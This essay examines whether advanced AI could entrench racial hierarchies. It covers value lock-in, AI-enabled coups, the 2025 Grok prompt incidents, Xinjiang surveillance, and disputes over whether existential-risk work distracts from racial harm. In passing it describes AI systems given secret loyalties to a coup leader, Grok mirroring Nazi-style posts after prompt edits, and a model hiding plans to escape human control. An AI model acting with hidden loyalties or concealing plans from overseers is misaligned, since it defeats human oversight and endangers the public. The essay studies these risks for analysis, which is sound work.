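Slavery and apartheid lasted because people in charge wanted them to, unlike some racial inequality, which lasts because nobody in charge has noticed it. If the claim about power is right, the people who control advanced AI would also want a racial order to last. To make it permanent, they would have to block every way such orders have ended before.

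### How value lock-in would work

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make this technically possible. Governments change course partly because leaders die, officials disobey and children grow up with different values from their parents. An institution run by AI systems could avoid these problems:

1. The founders record their goals in detail, for example in an AI system trained to share them or in an emulation of a founder's brain. Computers can compare copies of the record and repair any damage.
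2. AI systems run the institution. They don't age, so nobody with other ideas inherits their jobs.
3. When a question comes up that the founders never considered, the institution restarts a copy of the original system and follows its answer. It also uses these copies to detect and replace any system whose goals have drifted.
4. AI systems work as police and soldiers, so neither the staff nor the population can easily revolt.
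5. The institution becomes strong enough to defeat outside attackers, perhaps because most of the world's great powers agreed to set it up.

Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years. They mostly argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume that developers can give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. Nobody can yet do this reliably, so a founder who tried it with today's training methods might lock in a goal he did not intend.

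Apartheid South Africa shows how much would change, because several of the things that weakened apartheid depended on people whom AI could replace.

| What weakened apartheid | Under a locked-in AI regime |
|---|---|
| President P. W. Botha had a stroke, and his successor, F. W. de Klerk, freed Nelson Mandela | The founder's goals stay in force, so no successor can change course |
| Black workers went on strike | Machines do the work |
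| Some young white men refused military service | Machines do the fighting and policing |
| White voters backed reform in a 1992 referendum | The rulers don't need voters |
| Other countries imposed sanctions | Sanctions still hurt, unless the regime needs nothing from abroad |

Permanence is very hard to achieve because small risks accumulate. If a regime has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − p)^T. With a 1% annual risk, it has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance, it would need to cut the risk to about 0.07% a year. Even if AI removed every internal threat, a 0.5% annual risk of defeat by a foreign rival would leave the regime with less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

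Some supporters of the idea admit that it was thinly argued at first. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he had no in-depth technical report to support it, though he could link to informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper fills much of that gap, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

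### Could slavery or Nazism have lasted?

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, uses slavery to argue that moral progress isn't inevitable. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he suggests that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) says that for most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the slave trade saw it as unalterable. A small group of activists in London began campaigning against it in the late 1780s, and nobody could have predicted how fast their movement would spread.

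*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, criticises MacAskill's account of abolition as an example of a "strangely naive understanding of history". Giving so much credit to British campaigners risks leaving out the enslaved people who fought for their own freedom. In 1791 they revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and within three years France had abolished slavery in its colonies. Their role makes lock-in more worrying, because a government with machine soldiers could put down a revolt as well as ignore campaigners.

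MacAskill also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would look back on the murder of the Jews as moral progress. He concludes that we may be "very far away from the moral truth" ourselves, so we shouldn't lock in present-day Western values either. Even a well-meaning government that locked in today's values would lock in any racial prejudice its citizens hadn't yet recognised.

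Nazi rule lasted 12 years, and foreign armies ended it. AI police would have made a revolt harder but would not by themselves have stopped those armies. Nazi Germany is therefore better evidence that a racist movement can take over a powerful state than that it could keep power permanently.

MacAskill has since described other ways for values to persist. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he writes that people might live forever, pass their values on perfectly, or edit their own beliefs so that nothing could change them. A segregationist who feared becoming more tolerant could prevent it. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill says he isn't confident that events of this kind will happen. He expects the variance in how well the future could go to fall by about a third this century, so most of it would remain.

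### How control could narrow to a few people

Dictators have always needed other people's help. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe three ways this could happen.

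A head of state could replace staff who are loyal to the law with AI systems that are loyal to him. An AI company's leader, or a foreign spy, could also give a system a secret loyalty. If that system helped build the next generation of AI, it could pass the loyalty on, and armies might later buy machines without knowing whom the machines would obey. Finally, a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into an enemy's computers.

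None of this requires the plotters to be racist, but their machines would serve a racist equally well. An obedient machine would not lose a file or warn a family before the police arrived, as a human registrar might.

Concentrating power also makes the outcome depend more on a few people's character. Suppose one in twenty of the people who could end up in charge wants a racial order. If one of them rules alone, the chance of a racist ruler is 5%. If five rule by majority vote and are drawn independently from the same pool, the chance of a racist majority is about 0.1%. Real plotters choose allies who think like them, so five people who seized power together would give much less protection.

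Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. These measures would also make it harder to build a racial order. They would work less well against a racist government that had won an election and changed the law first, because its orders would be legal.

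### What happened to Grok

Owners can already change how a chatbot talks about race, as two incidents in 2025 showed. Both involved xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions on Elon Musk's social network X.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, animals or taxes. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot is given before it answers. It said an employee had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy (Newsday, 2025). The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

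The instruction controlled the topics of Grok's replies better than their conclusions. Its reply about a baseball player's pay brought up the claim of genocide but called it "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as "imagined".

In the second and worse incident, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and recommended camps. A few days earlier, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek quotes experts who thought that Grok's instructions and training data probably both contributed. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

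xAI's own investigation blamed different instructions. In the statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had removed lines one by one to find the culprits. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. If a user wrote like a Nazi, Grok would therefore tend to do the same. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that the faulty update was active for 16 hours. Willison noticed that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published. The openness that xAI had promised in May had therefore not let the public see an instruction that it later blamed.

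Musk's control also had limits. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the *Times* put the same political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. But editing a prompt is an easy and superficial way to change a model, and an owner who retrained it could probably shift its answers further. Retraining could also make a model less biased, as Arctotherium suspects xAI did with Grok 4 Fast.

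If xAI's explanations are right, the company was not trying to rank people by race in either incident. The incidents are still relevant to the claim about power, because a few sentences changed how one system spoke to a huge number of people at once. Users noticed quickly because Grok posts in public. The public would not have had that chance if someone had made the same change to a system that privately advised the police.

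### Surveillance of Uyghurs

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the state has used such systems against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority who speak a Turkic language. From about 2017, the authorities sent very large numbers of them to camps, along with Kazakhs and other Muslims. The government called the camps vocational training centres and said it was fighting terrorism and extremism.

Police in Xinjiang used a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the program's mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app prompted officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using unusually large amounts of electricity or avoiding the front door of their home. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative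 Journalists published in the *China Cables* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, for "education and training" and took another 706 into criminal detention.

Other software sorted people by inherited facial features, which is a clear case of racialisation. Paul Mozur reported in the *New York Times* in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used face recognition 500,000 times in one month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. A Uyghur who gave up his religion and language might have avoided some of the app's triggers in Xinjiang, but he could not have avoided a camera that looked for Uyghur faces.

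The Chinese case is the best evidence for the claim about power, because a government used AI to help control a people it had singled out partly by descent. But the technology was crude, and the system needed many police officers, informants and guards. The case shows that AI can make ethnic repression more thorough, but it doesn't yet show that AI can keep the repression going without people. China's current leaders or their successors could still end the policy.

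### Why it might not happen

Rival powers are the biggest obstacle to making a racial order permanent. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson doubts that one organisation would use AI to take over the world (*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). Companies in the United States and China build strong AI, and some publish models that anyone with enough computers can run. As long as several countries have comparable systems, none can easily impose its racial order on the rest.

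Competition between countries can also put pressure on governments to reduce racism. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end school segregation, arguing in part that racial discrimination helped Communist propaganda. However, rival powers don't have to care about each other's minorities. Two governments armed with AI could agree not to interfere with each other, and each could then make its own racial order permanent. Competition would also stop restraining a country that gained a large enough lead, which could happen quickly if AI systems sped up AI research.

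Many people who might seize power would have no interest in race. An executive may want money, and a president may want to stay in office. AI could also weaken the practical motives for racial rule. A dictator with machine soldiers would need a loyal racial group less, and a mine owner with robots would gain nothing from low-paid Black miners.

But the same change would make racism easier to sustain for anyone who wanted it for its own sake. Apartheid's leaders hurt the economy by keeping most of the population out of skilled jobs, because it needed skilled workers. If machines did all the skilled work, excluding people would do almost no economic harm, and those excluded would lose the power to strike. Advanced AI would therefore probably make racial rule less useful to cynical rulers but easier for committed racists, and nobody knows which kind is more likely to gain control.

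Laws and public resistance are most useful early. Voters can demand limits on police use of face recognition, courts can enforce equal treatment, and engineers can refuse to build a system that picks out one race. They have more influence while the state still depends on taxpayers and human staff. If they wait until machines can replace those people, it might be too late.

### Race, class, nation or party?

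In his essay "Hyper-Racism" (2014), the British philosopher Nick Land predicts that a successful elite will keep marrying within itself until it begins to split off as a new species. He welcomes this future, which most writers on this subject fear. He thinks social status reflects inherited ability, and he sees little point in ordinary white nationalism. In *Speculative Whiteness*, Jordan Carroll explains that Land would admit high-status East Asians to the elite but shares white nationalists' hostility to Black people. Land applies old racist stereotypes to the masses, describing them as violent, lazy and oversexed, so his supposed hierarchy of ability is also racial.

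The forecast in Land's essay is poor biology, because wealth depends on inherited money, schooling and discrimination as well as genes, so marrying a rich person is a very unreliable way to choose genes. A small amount of marriage between classes in each generation would also stop the classes from drifting far apart genetically. Genetic engineering might divide people faster, but then access to the technology would matter much more than who married whom. Land's essay gives no good reason to expect a divided future, though it shows that some people would want one.

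An order is racial if a person at the bottom would stay there because of her ancestry, even if she became rich, changed citizenship and became loyal to the rulers. If wealth would lift her to the top, the order is based on class. If new citizenship would, it is based on nation, and if loyalty would, it is based on party.

The system in Xinjiang combines party rule with ethnic hierarchy. The Chinese Communist Party also imprisons dissidents from the Han majority, so loyalty clearly matters, but loyalty did not reliably protect Uyghurs. Tashpolat Tiyip, a Party member and the president of Xinjiang University, disappeared into detention in 2017. With much better AI, the Party could make both its rule and the ethnic hierarchy last longer.

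Elsewhere, an order based on class or nation seems more likely than one designed around race, because more of the people close to power want wealth or national advantage than want racial rule. Such an order could still have large racial effects. Suppose a government permanently protects everyone's existing property, and all income now comes from owning AI systems. The racial group that owned most at the start keeps the largest income, even though no official considers race. Marriage between races could slowly mix the owning class if owners die and leave their property to their children. But if owners live forever, as MacAskill thinks they might, the racial make-up of that class could stay the same because nobody inherits anything.

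## Does attention to existential risk draw attention away from racial harm?

A hospital program that overlooks sick Black patients does harm today, whoever ends up controlling a superintelligence. Critics who make the distraction argument say that people who warn about extinction draw attention, money and political effort away from fixing this kind of harm.

Attention to existential risk draws attention away from racial harm only if racial harm would otherwise get more. Showing that existential risk gets more attention than racial harm doesn't establish this. The claim could be true of funding or law but false of public concern or research, and the evidence for each is different.

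### The charge

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made an early version of the charge. It urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan of University College Cork argues that talk of superintelligence turns urgent questions about biased software and workers' rights into abstract puzzles. He thinks this suits AI companies, which can present themselves as humanity's guardians while avoiding ordinary regulation. Elon Musk, for example, has warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, while his AI company releases nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde into the air of Boxtown, a largely Black community in Memphis.

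Silva and Oduro argue that attention to existential risk draws attention away from anti-Black racism in particular. They say that people in AI safety have used money and political influence to overshadow AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination. Using Wynter's concept of Man, they argue that people in AI safety decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias.

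Their most concrete example is the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which list the dangerous abilities that would require a company to add safeguards. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users. Nvidia's is an exception because it refers cases of unlawful discrimination "at scale" to an ethics committee.

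### What Tegmark and Hinton said

Silva and Oduro support their account of the field's priorities with two quotations from 2023, but they leave out important parts of both.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". He was replying to Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had complained that the mostly white men now warning about AI had ignored women who warned of existing harms years earlier. According to the transcript, Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, Tegmark first said he strongly supported everything Petty had said. He also refused to choose between the risks, and compared doing so to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from preventing strokes. Straight after the quoted words, he called on people to "tackle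 all the issues".

The other quotation is from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. As quoted in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), he added in the same sentence that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

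So neither man was telling people to ignore racial harm. But the full quotations don't refute the charge, because Hinton does rank the two threats, and it is easy to say that every issue deserves attention. Petty replied that ethics researchers had always been willing to cooperate, and that companies had dismissed them. Fortune (2023) quotes Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, who was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his years at Google, especially after Gebru lost her job there. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had kept quiet about Gebru because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened.

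A ranking like Hinton's doesn't have to come from indifference to Black people. Two people who care equally about racism will rank the threats differently if one thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks the chance is one in a million. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. But the paper compared optimists with pessimists, not safety researchers with critics like Gebru. Social position could also influence the forecasts. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's AI ethics team, told Rolling Stone that the people who worry most about extinction rarely suffer from structural inequality.

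### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

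If stories about extinction distract people from immediate risks, they should lower people's ratings of those risks. The table shows how these ratings changed. The P-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
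| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes goes in the direction the distraction argument predicts. That change just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

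This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because each participant read the headlines only once. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk, since they could rate both a 10. The immediate risks included job losses and misinformation as well as bias, so the results don't isolate concern about race. Hoes is suitably modest in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

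The risk of extinction may not attract much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about it have failed to mobilise people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern about AI. Racism is not among those topics, so if anything is drawing the public's attention away from racial harm, it could be concern about unemployment as easily as concern about extinction.

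### Research on race

What the public worries about need not match what researchers study. Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. They defined safety as research on aligning, understanding or securing very capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Language models then classified the papers:

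1. A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It chose ethics or safety for 8,374 papers, including doubtful cases.
2. A second DeepSeek model reread those papers and removed the ones that treated ethics or safety as a side issue. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.
3. The second model also recorded whether each abstract mentioned harm to people, whether it dealt with race, which communities it named, and whether it described the harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics.
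4. A model from another company repeated the work on samples. One of the two researchers then judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original label in 73% of cases.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when safety overtook ethics. The two fields treat race very differently.

| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
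| All papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people | 11% | 78% |
| Use data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Mention race at all | 8 | 442 |
| Focus on race | 2 | 252 |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |

Only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm in safety terms, either alone or alongside ethics terms. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Silva and Oduro said in advance that some findings would count against their view, such as race research spreading through the mainstream conferences alongside safety research, but that did not happen.

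But part of the gap comes from Silva and Oduro's definitions. Their rules put most research on social bias in language models under ethics, so a paper on whether chatbots are biased against African American English would usually count as ethics, even if a safety team wrote it. They acknowledge this problem and offer three measures that they say avoid it: how often safety papers mention race, which vocabulary papers use, and where papers appear. The first measure doesn't avoid it, because the rules had already excluded most papers on racial bias from the safety class. The 3 papers out of 254 are therefore better evidence of a divide than the 8 out of 2,182.

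An abstract may also not mention race even when the paper covers it. For example, a team that tries to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers might test for racist ones and report the results only in a table.

Few of these safety papers are about catastrophe, which is a bigger problem for the distraction argument. Nearly three quarters are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers are mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the catastrophic-risk topics that Silva and Oduro single out. By their count, the conferences published nine times as many papers focused on race.

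The figure of 28 understates the work on extreme risks, because many researchers study interpretability out of fear of a catastrophe, and much of the work appears outside these conferences. Even so, the growth in safety papers is a poor measure of attention to the risk of extinction.

Ethics research grew alongside safety research, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from about 5% to 6% of all papers. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all papers. The one sign that safety displaced ethics is that ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at the machine learning and language conferences in 2025. Ethics might also have grown faster everywhere if safety had not attracted so many researchers. Someone could test this by checking how many current safety researchers used to work on bias.

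Several papers show that AI safety methods, such as toxicity filters and alignment training, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. This finding matters whether or not safety research has drawn attention away from racial harm. The researchers presented this work as ethics, so a safety team that searched only for papers about "safety" could miss the evidence that its own filter discriminates.

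### Two groups of researchers

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, using a broader definition of safety. Of the collaborations, 83.1% were between authors in the same field, compared with about half if authors had paired up at random. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled.

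*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds a similar divide in subject matter. In its sample, algorithmic bias and fairness are discussed mainly in the ethics papers, while terms for catastrophic risk appear only in the safety papers.

Some of the other network results are less dramatic than they sound. Roytburg and Miller report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and conclude that the link between the fields is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration is unrelated to safety and ethics. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields.

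Two research communities can also work separately without one drawing attention away from the other. Heart surgeons and brain surgeons rarely write papers together, but that doesn't mean one group is taking the other's patients. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one source of the divide and deliberately don't judge whether it is right.

### Funding

Crowding out is more plausible with money, because a donor can't spend the same dollar twice. O'Sullivan argues that donors linked to effective altruism have put significant sums into AI safety, and that this funding attracts young researchers. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) similarly argues, citing earlier work, that funders prefer visible, future-oriented projects to research on bias.

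Differences in funding and cost make the imbalance worse. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), past grant programmes such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants mainly supported technical safety. A computational paper can cost under $1,000, whereas a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. This disadvantages research on racial harm, because 21% of the papers that name Black communities use human participants, compared with about 1% of safety papers.

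All of this is evidence that safety gets more money, but not that it takes money from research on race. That depends on what the donors would have done otherwise. A billionaire who worries about extinction might have paid for pandemic prevention instead, in which case research on race lost nothing. But when a university has only one vacancy, hiring a safety researcher can mean turning away a candidate who studies race. A good test would compare universities that received large safety grants with similar ones that didn't, and count the AI ethics posts at each before and after the grants.

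Fear of extinction is also hard to blame for how companies treat their own staff. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, although Google says she resigned. Twitter cut Chowdhury's team after Musk bought the company in 2022. Both happened before the public warnings about extinction in 2023. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) finds that mentions of "safety" in OpenAI's texts rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, but that ethics had never been an organising theme in them, so there was little for safety to replace. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and academics already give high priority to discrimination and hate speech, partly because companies have to obey laws against them.

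### Law and government

O'Sullivan says political energy has focused on hypothetical future systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and discrimination, but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. The European Union's AI Act regulates present harms as well as risks from the most powerful models, which shows that one law can address both.

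Britain is the clearest case of a government shifting its attention from racial harm to existential risk. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, its plans included testing for biased outputs. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks rather than on bias. This looks like crowding out, although those risks include crime and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity's survival.

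*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that when African governments discuss the risks of AI, they concentrate on problems such as algorithmic bias, privacy and job losses, and pay little attention to the risks of the most advanced systems. Among these governments, Morocco's has put the most emphasis on the risks of advanced systems.

Enthusiasm for rapid AI development may be drawing attention away from both existential risk and racial harm. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) argues that a push for rapid innovation and competition between countries has eclipsed debate on both safety and ethics. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, removing its civil-rights provisions and its requirements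 for developers of large models. His administration then proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which could have blocked state laws against both biased hiring software and catastrophic risks. Congress rejected the moratorium, but the states have shown some of the same enthusiasm for AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one, and found that they consistently emphasised benefits over risks and tended to discuss risks briefly and vaguely.

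## Can existential risk and racial harm be treated as one problem?

If enthusiasm for rapid AI development is crowding out concern about existential risk and racial harm, people who worry about either have a practical reason to work together. Some writers go further and argue that the two problems overlap, because they share causes and because present harms could build up into a catastrophe. If these writers are right, some of the same laws and tests would reduce both.

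### Common causes

A badly chosen goal can cause both racial harm and existential risk. A hospital program that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs passed over sick Black patients, and a superintelligence with an equally careless goal could do far more damage. Opacity is another shared cause. Models' explanations of biased hiring decisions never mentioned race, and a model that planned to escape human control would have even more reason to conceal its plan. Concentrated power also contributes to both problems, since an unaccountable ruler can ignore a persecuted minority as easily as a safety warning.

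Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, suggested a deeper cause in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Baum (2016) wrote that much AI research, whether on speech recognition or superintelligence, tries to make systems more capable for its own sake. While that continues, people worried about short-term harms and people worried about long-term ones "both face an uphill battle".

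Even if existential risk and racial harm have a common cause, a remedy for one may not help with the other. When researchers edited race out of hiring models' internal representations, they nearly closed the racial gaps, but they learned nothing about whether those models would resist a shutdown. Learning to read such representations in general could help with both problems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives this as an example of a method that has moved between the fields. Researchers wanted interpretable models because of social harms, and they now study models' inner workings to prevent catastrophes as well.

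### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on why

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made an early argument for cooperation in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argue that people who worry about distant risks should take an interest in present problems, because today's policies and partnerships could shape what happens later. For example, a discrimination case that gave investigators the right to inspect an AI system's records would help anyone who later suspected such a system of deceiving its owners. They also argue that people who work on present problems could borrow methods of forecasting and contingency planning from those who study distant risks.

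Some of the disagreement comes from the words "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) point out that people who use these words often mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far away its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. Racial bias in today's software usually counts as near-term. But Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices of current algorithms could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality", which would make them a long-term effect of present technology. A budget rule that gave one race less money every year would be an example. Clearer vocabulary won't remove every disagreement, because someone who thinks society should help its worst-off members first may choose to work on racial justice whatever she believes about superintelligence.

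People can support the same policy for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. They recommend it when people can't settle a disagreement soon but face an urgent practical problem, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. They also argue from history that a united community has more influence. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policies and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have missed their chance to influence policy.

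Stix and Maas suggest four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and technologies that let the powerful control what people see and believe. Racial discrimination isn't one of them, though they mention a law on AI in job interviews as an example of regulation that followed public incidents. They admit that such agreements can break down when circumstances change and can cut short a debate that might have led to a better policy. An agreement can also be too vague to matter. Even if everyone signed a statement that developers should act responsibly, it wouldn't protect job applicants from discrimination.

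Another approach is to widen the field of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. Research on racial bias would then count, but the paper notes that this view conflicts with a tendency to define the field by future catastrophes. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) want to change the field's methods as well. They argue that only a "sociotechnical approach", which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, can limit both current and potential dangers. For the hospital program, this would mean asking who bought the software and why Black patients cost less, as well as checking the code.

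In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that safety research already covers far more than extinction. The most common subject was how systems handle noisy data and unusual inputs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that equating safety with existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and lead people who doubt forecasts of existential catastrophe to resist safety measures in general. They want a broader field that still includes existential risk.

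Their search favoured breadth because it included words such as "robust" as well as "safe" and excluded online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. More importantly here, none of their eight categories of risk is discrimination, which shows that a broad field can still leave out race.

### How small harms could add up

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh calls the risk of such an event "decisive", and the usual example is a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. She contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it collapses permanently after a shock it would once have survived.

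Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers break in through household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

A simple model shows why the earlier damage matters. Suppose a severe shock has a probability s of occurring each year, and society recovers from a shock with probability r. The chance of a permanent collapse within T years is then:

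1 − (1 − s(1 − r))^T

If the chance of a shock is 2% each year and society recovers from 99% of shocks, the chance of collapse within a century is about 2%. If accumulated damage lowers the recovery rate to 90%, the chance of collapse rises to about 18%, even though shocks are no more common.

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, so interconnection better explains how crises spread than why their damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much accumulated harm would be too much, and calls for simulations to study the question.

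Race plays a small part in her scenario. Discrimination is on her list of social risks, but it appears in the story only as "discriminatory profiling", and she says in a note that not all social risks have existential implications. Race could play a larger part. For example, people whom police software had wrongly flagged for years might ignore an official order to evacuate. But oppression can also be stable. Slavery lasted more than two centuries in what became the United States. If AI made a racial order even more stable, its victims would be worse off, but an analysis limited to signs of collapse would miss that harm.

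### Is anti-Blackness itself an existential catastrophe?

Silva and Oduro think harm to Black people can be catastrophic without causing a general collapse. Following Wynter, they argue that anti-Blackness "is, indeed, catastrophic" because it justified slavery and colonialism and reorganised land, labour and knowledge worldwide to serve a small elite.

This is hard to dispute as history. Slave traders shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic, which was a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. An existential catastrophe is narrower. Bostrom's definition, which Kasirzadeh quotes, requires the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Atlantic slavery does not meet this definition because people ended it.

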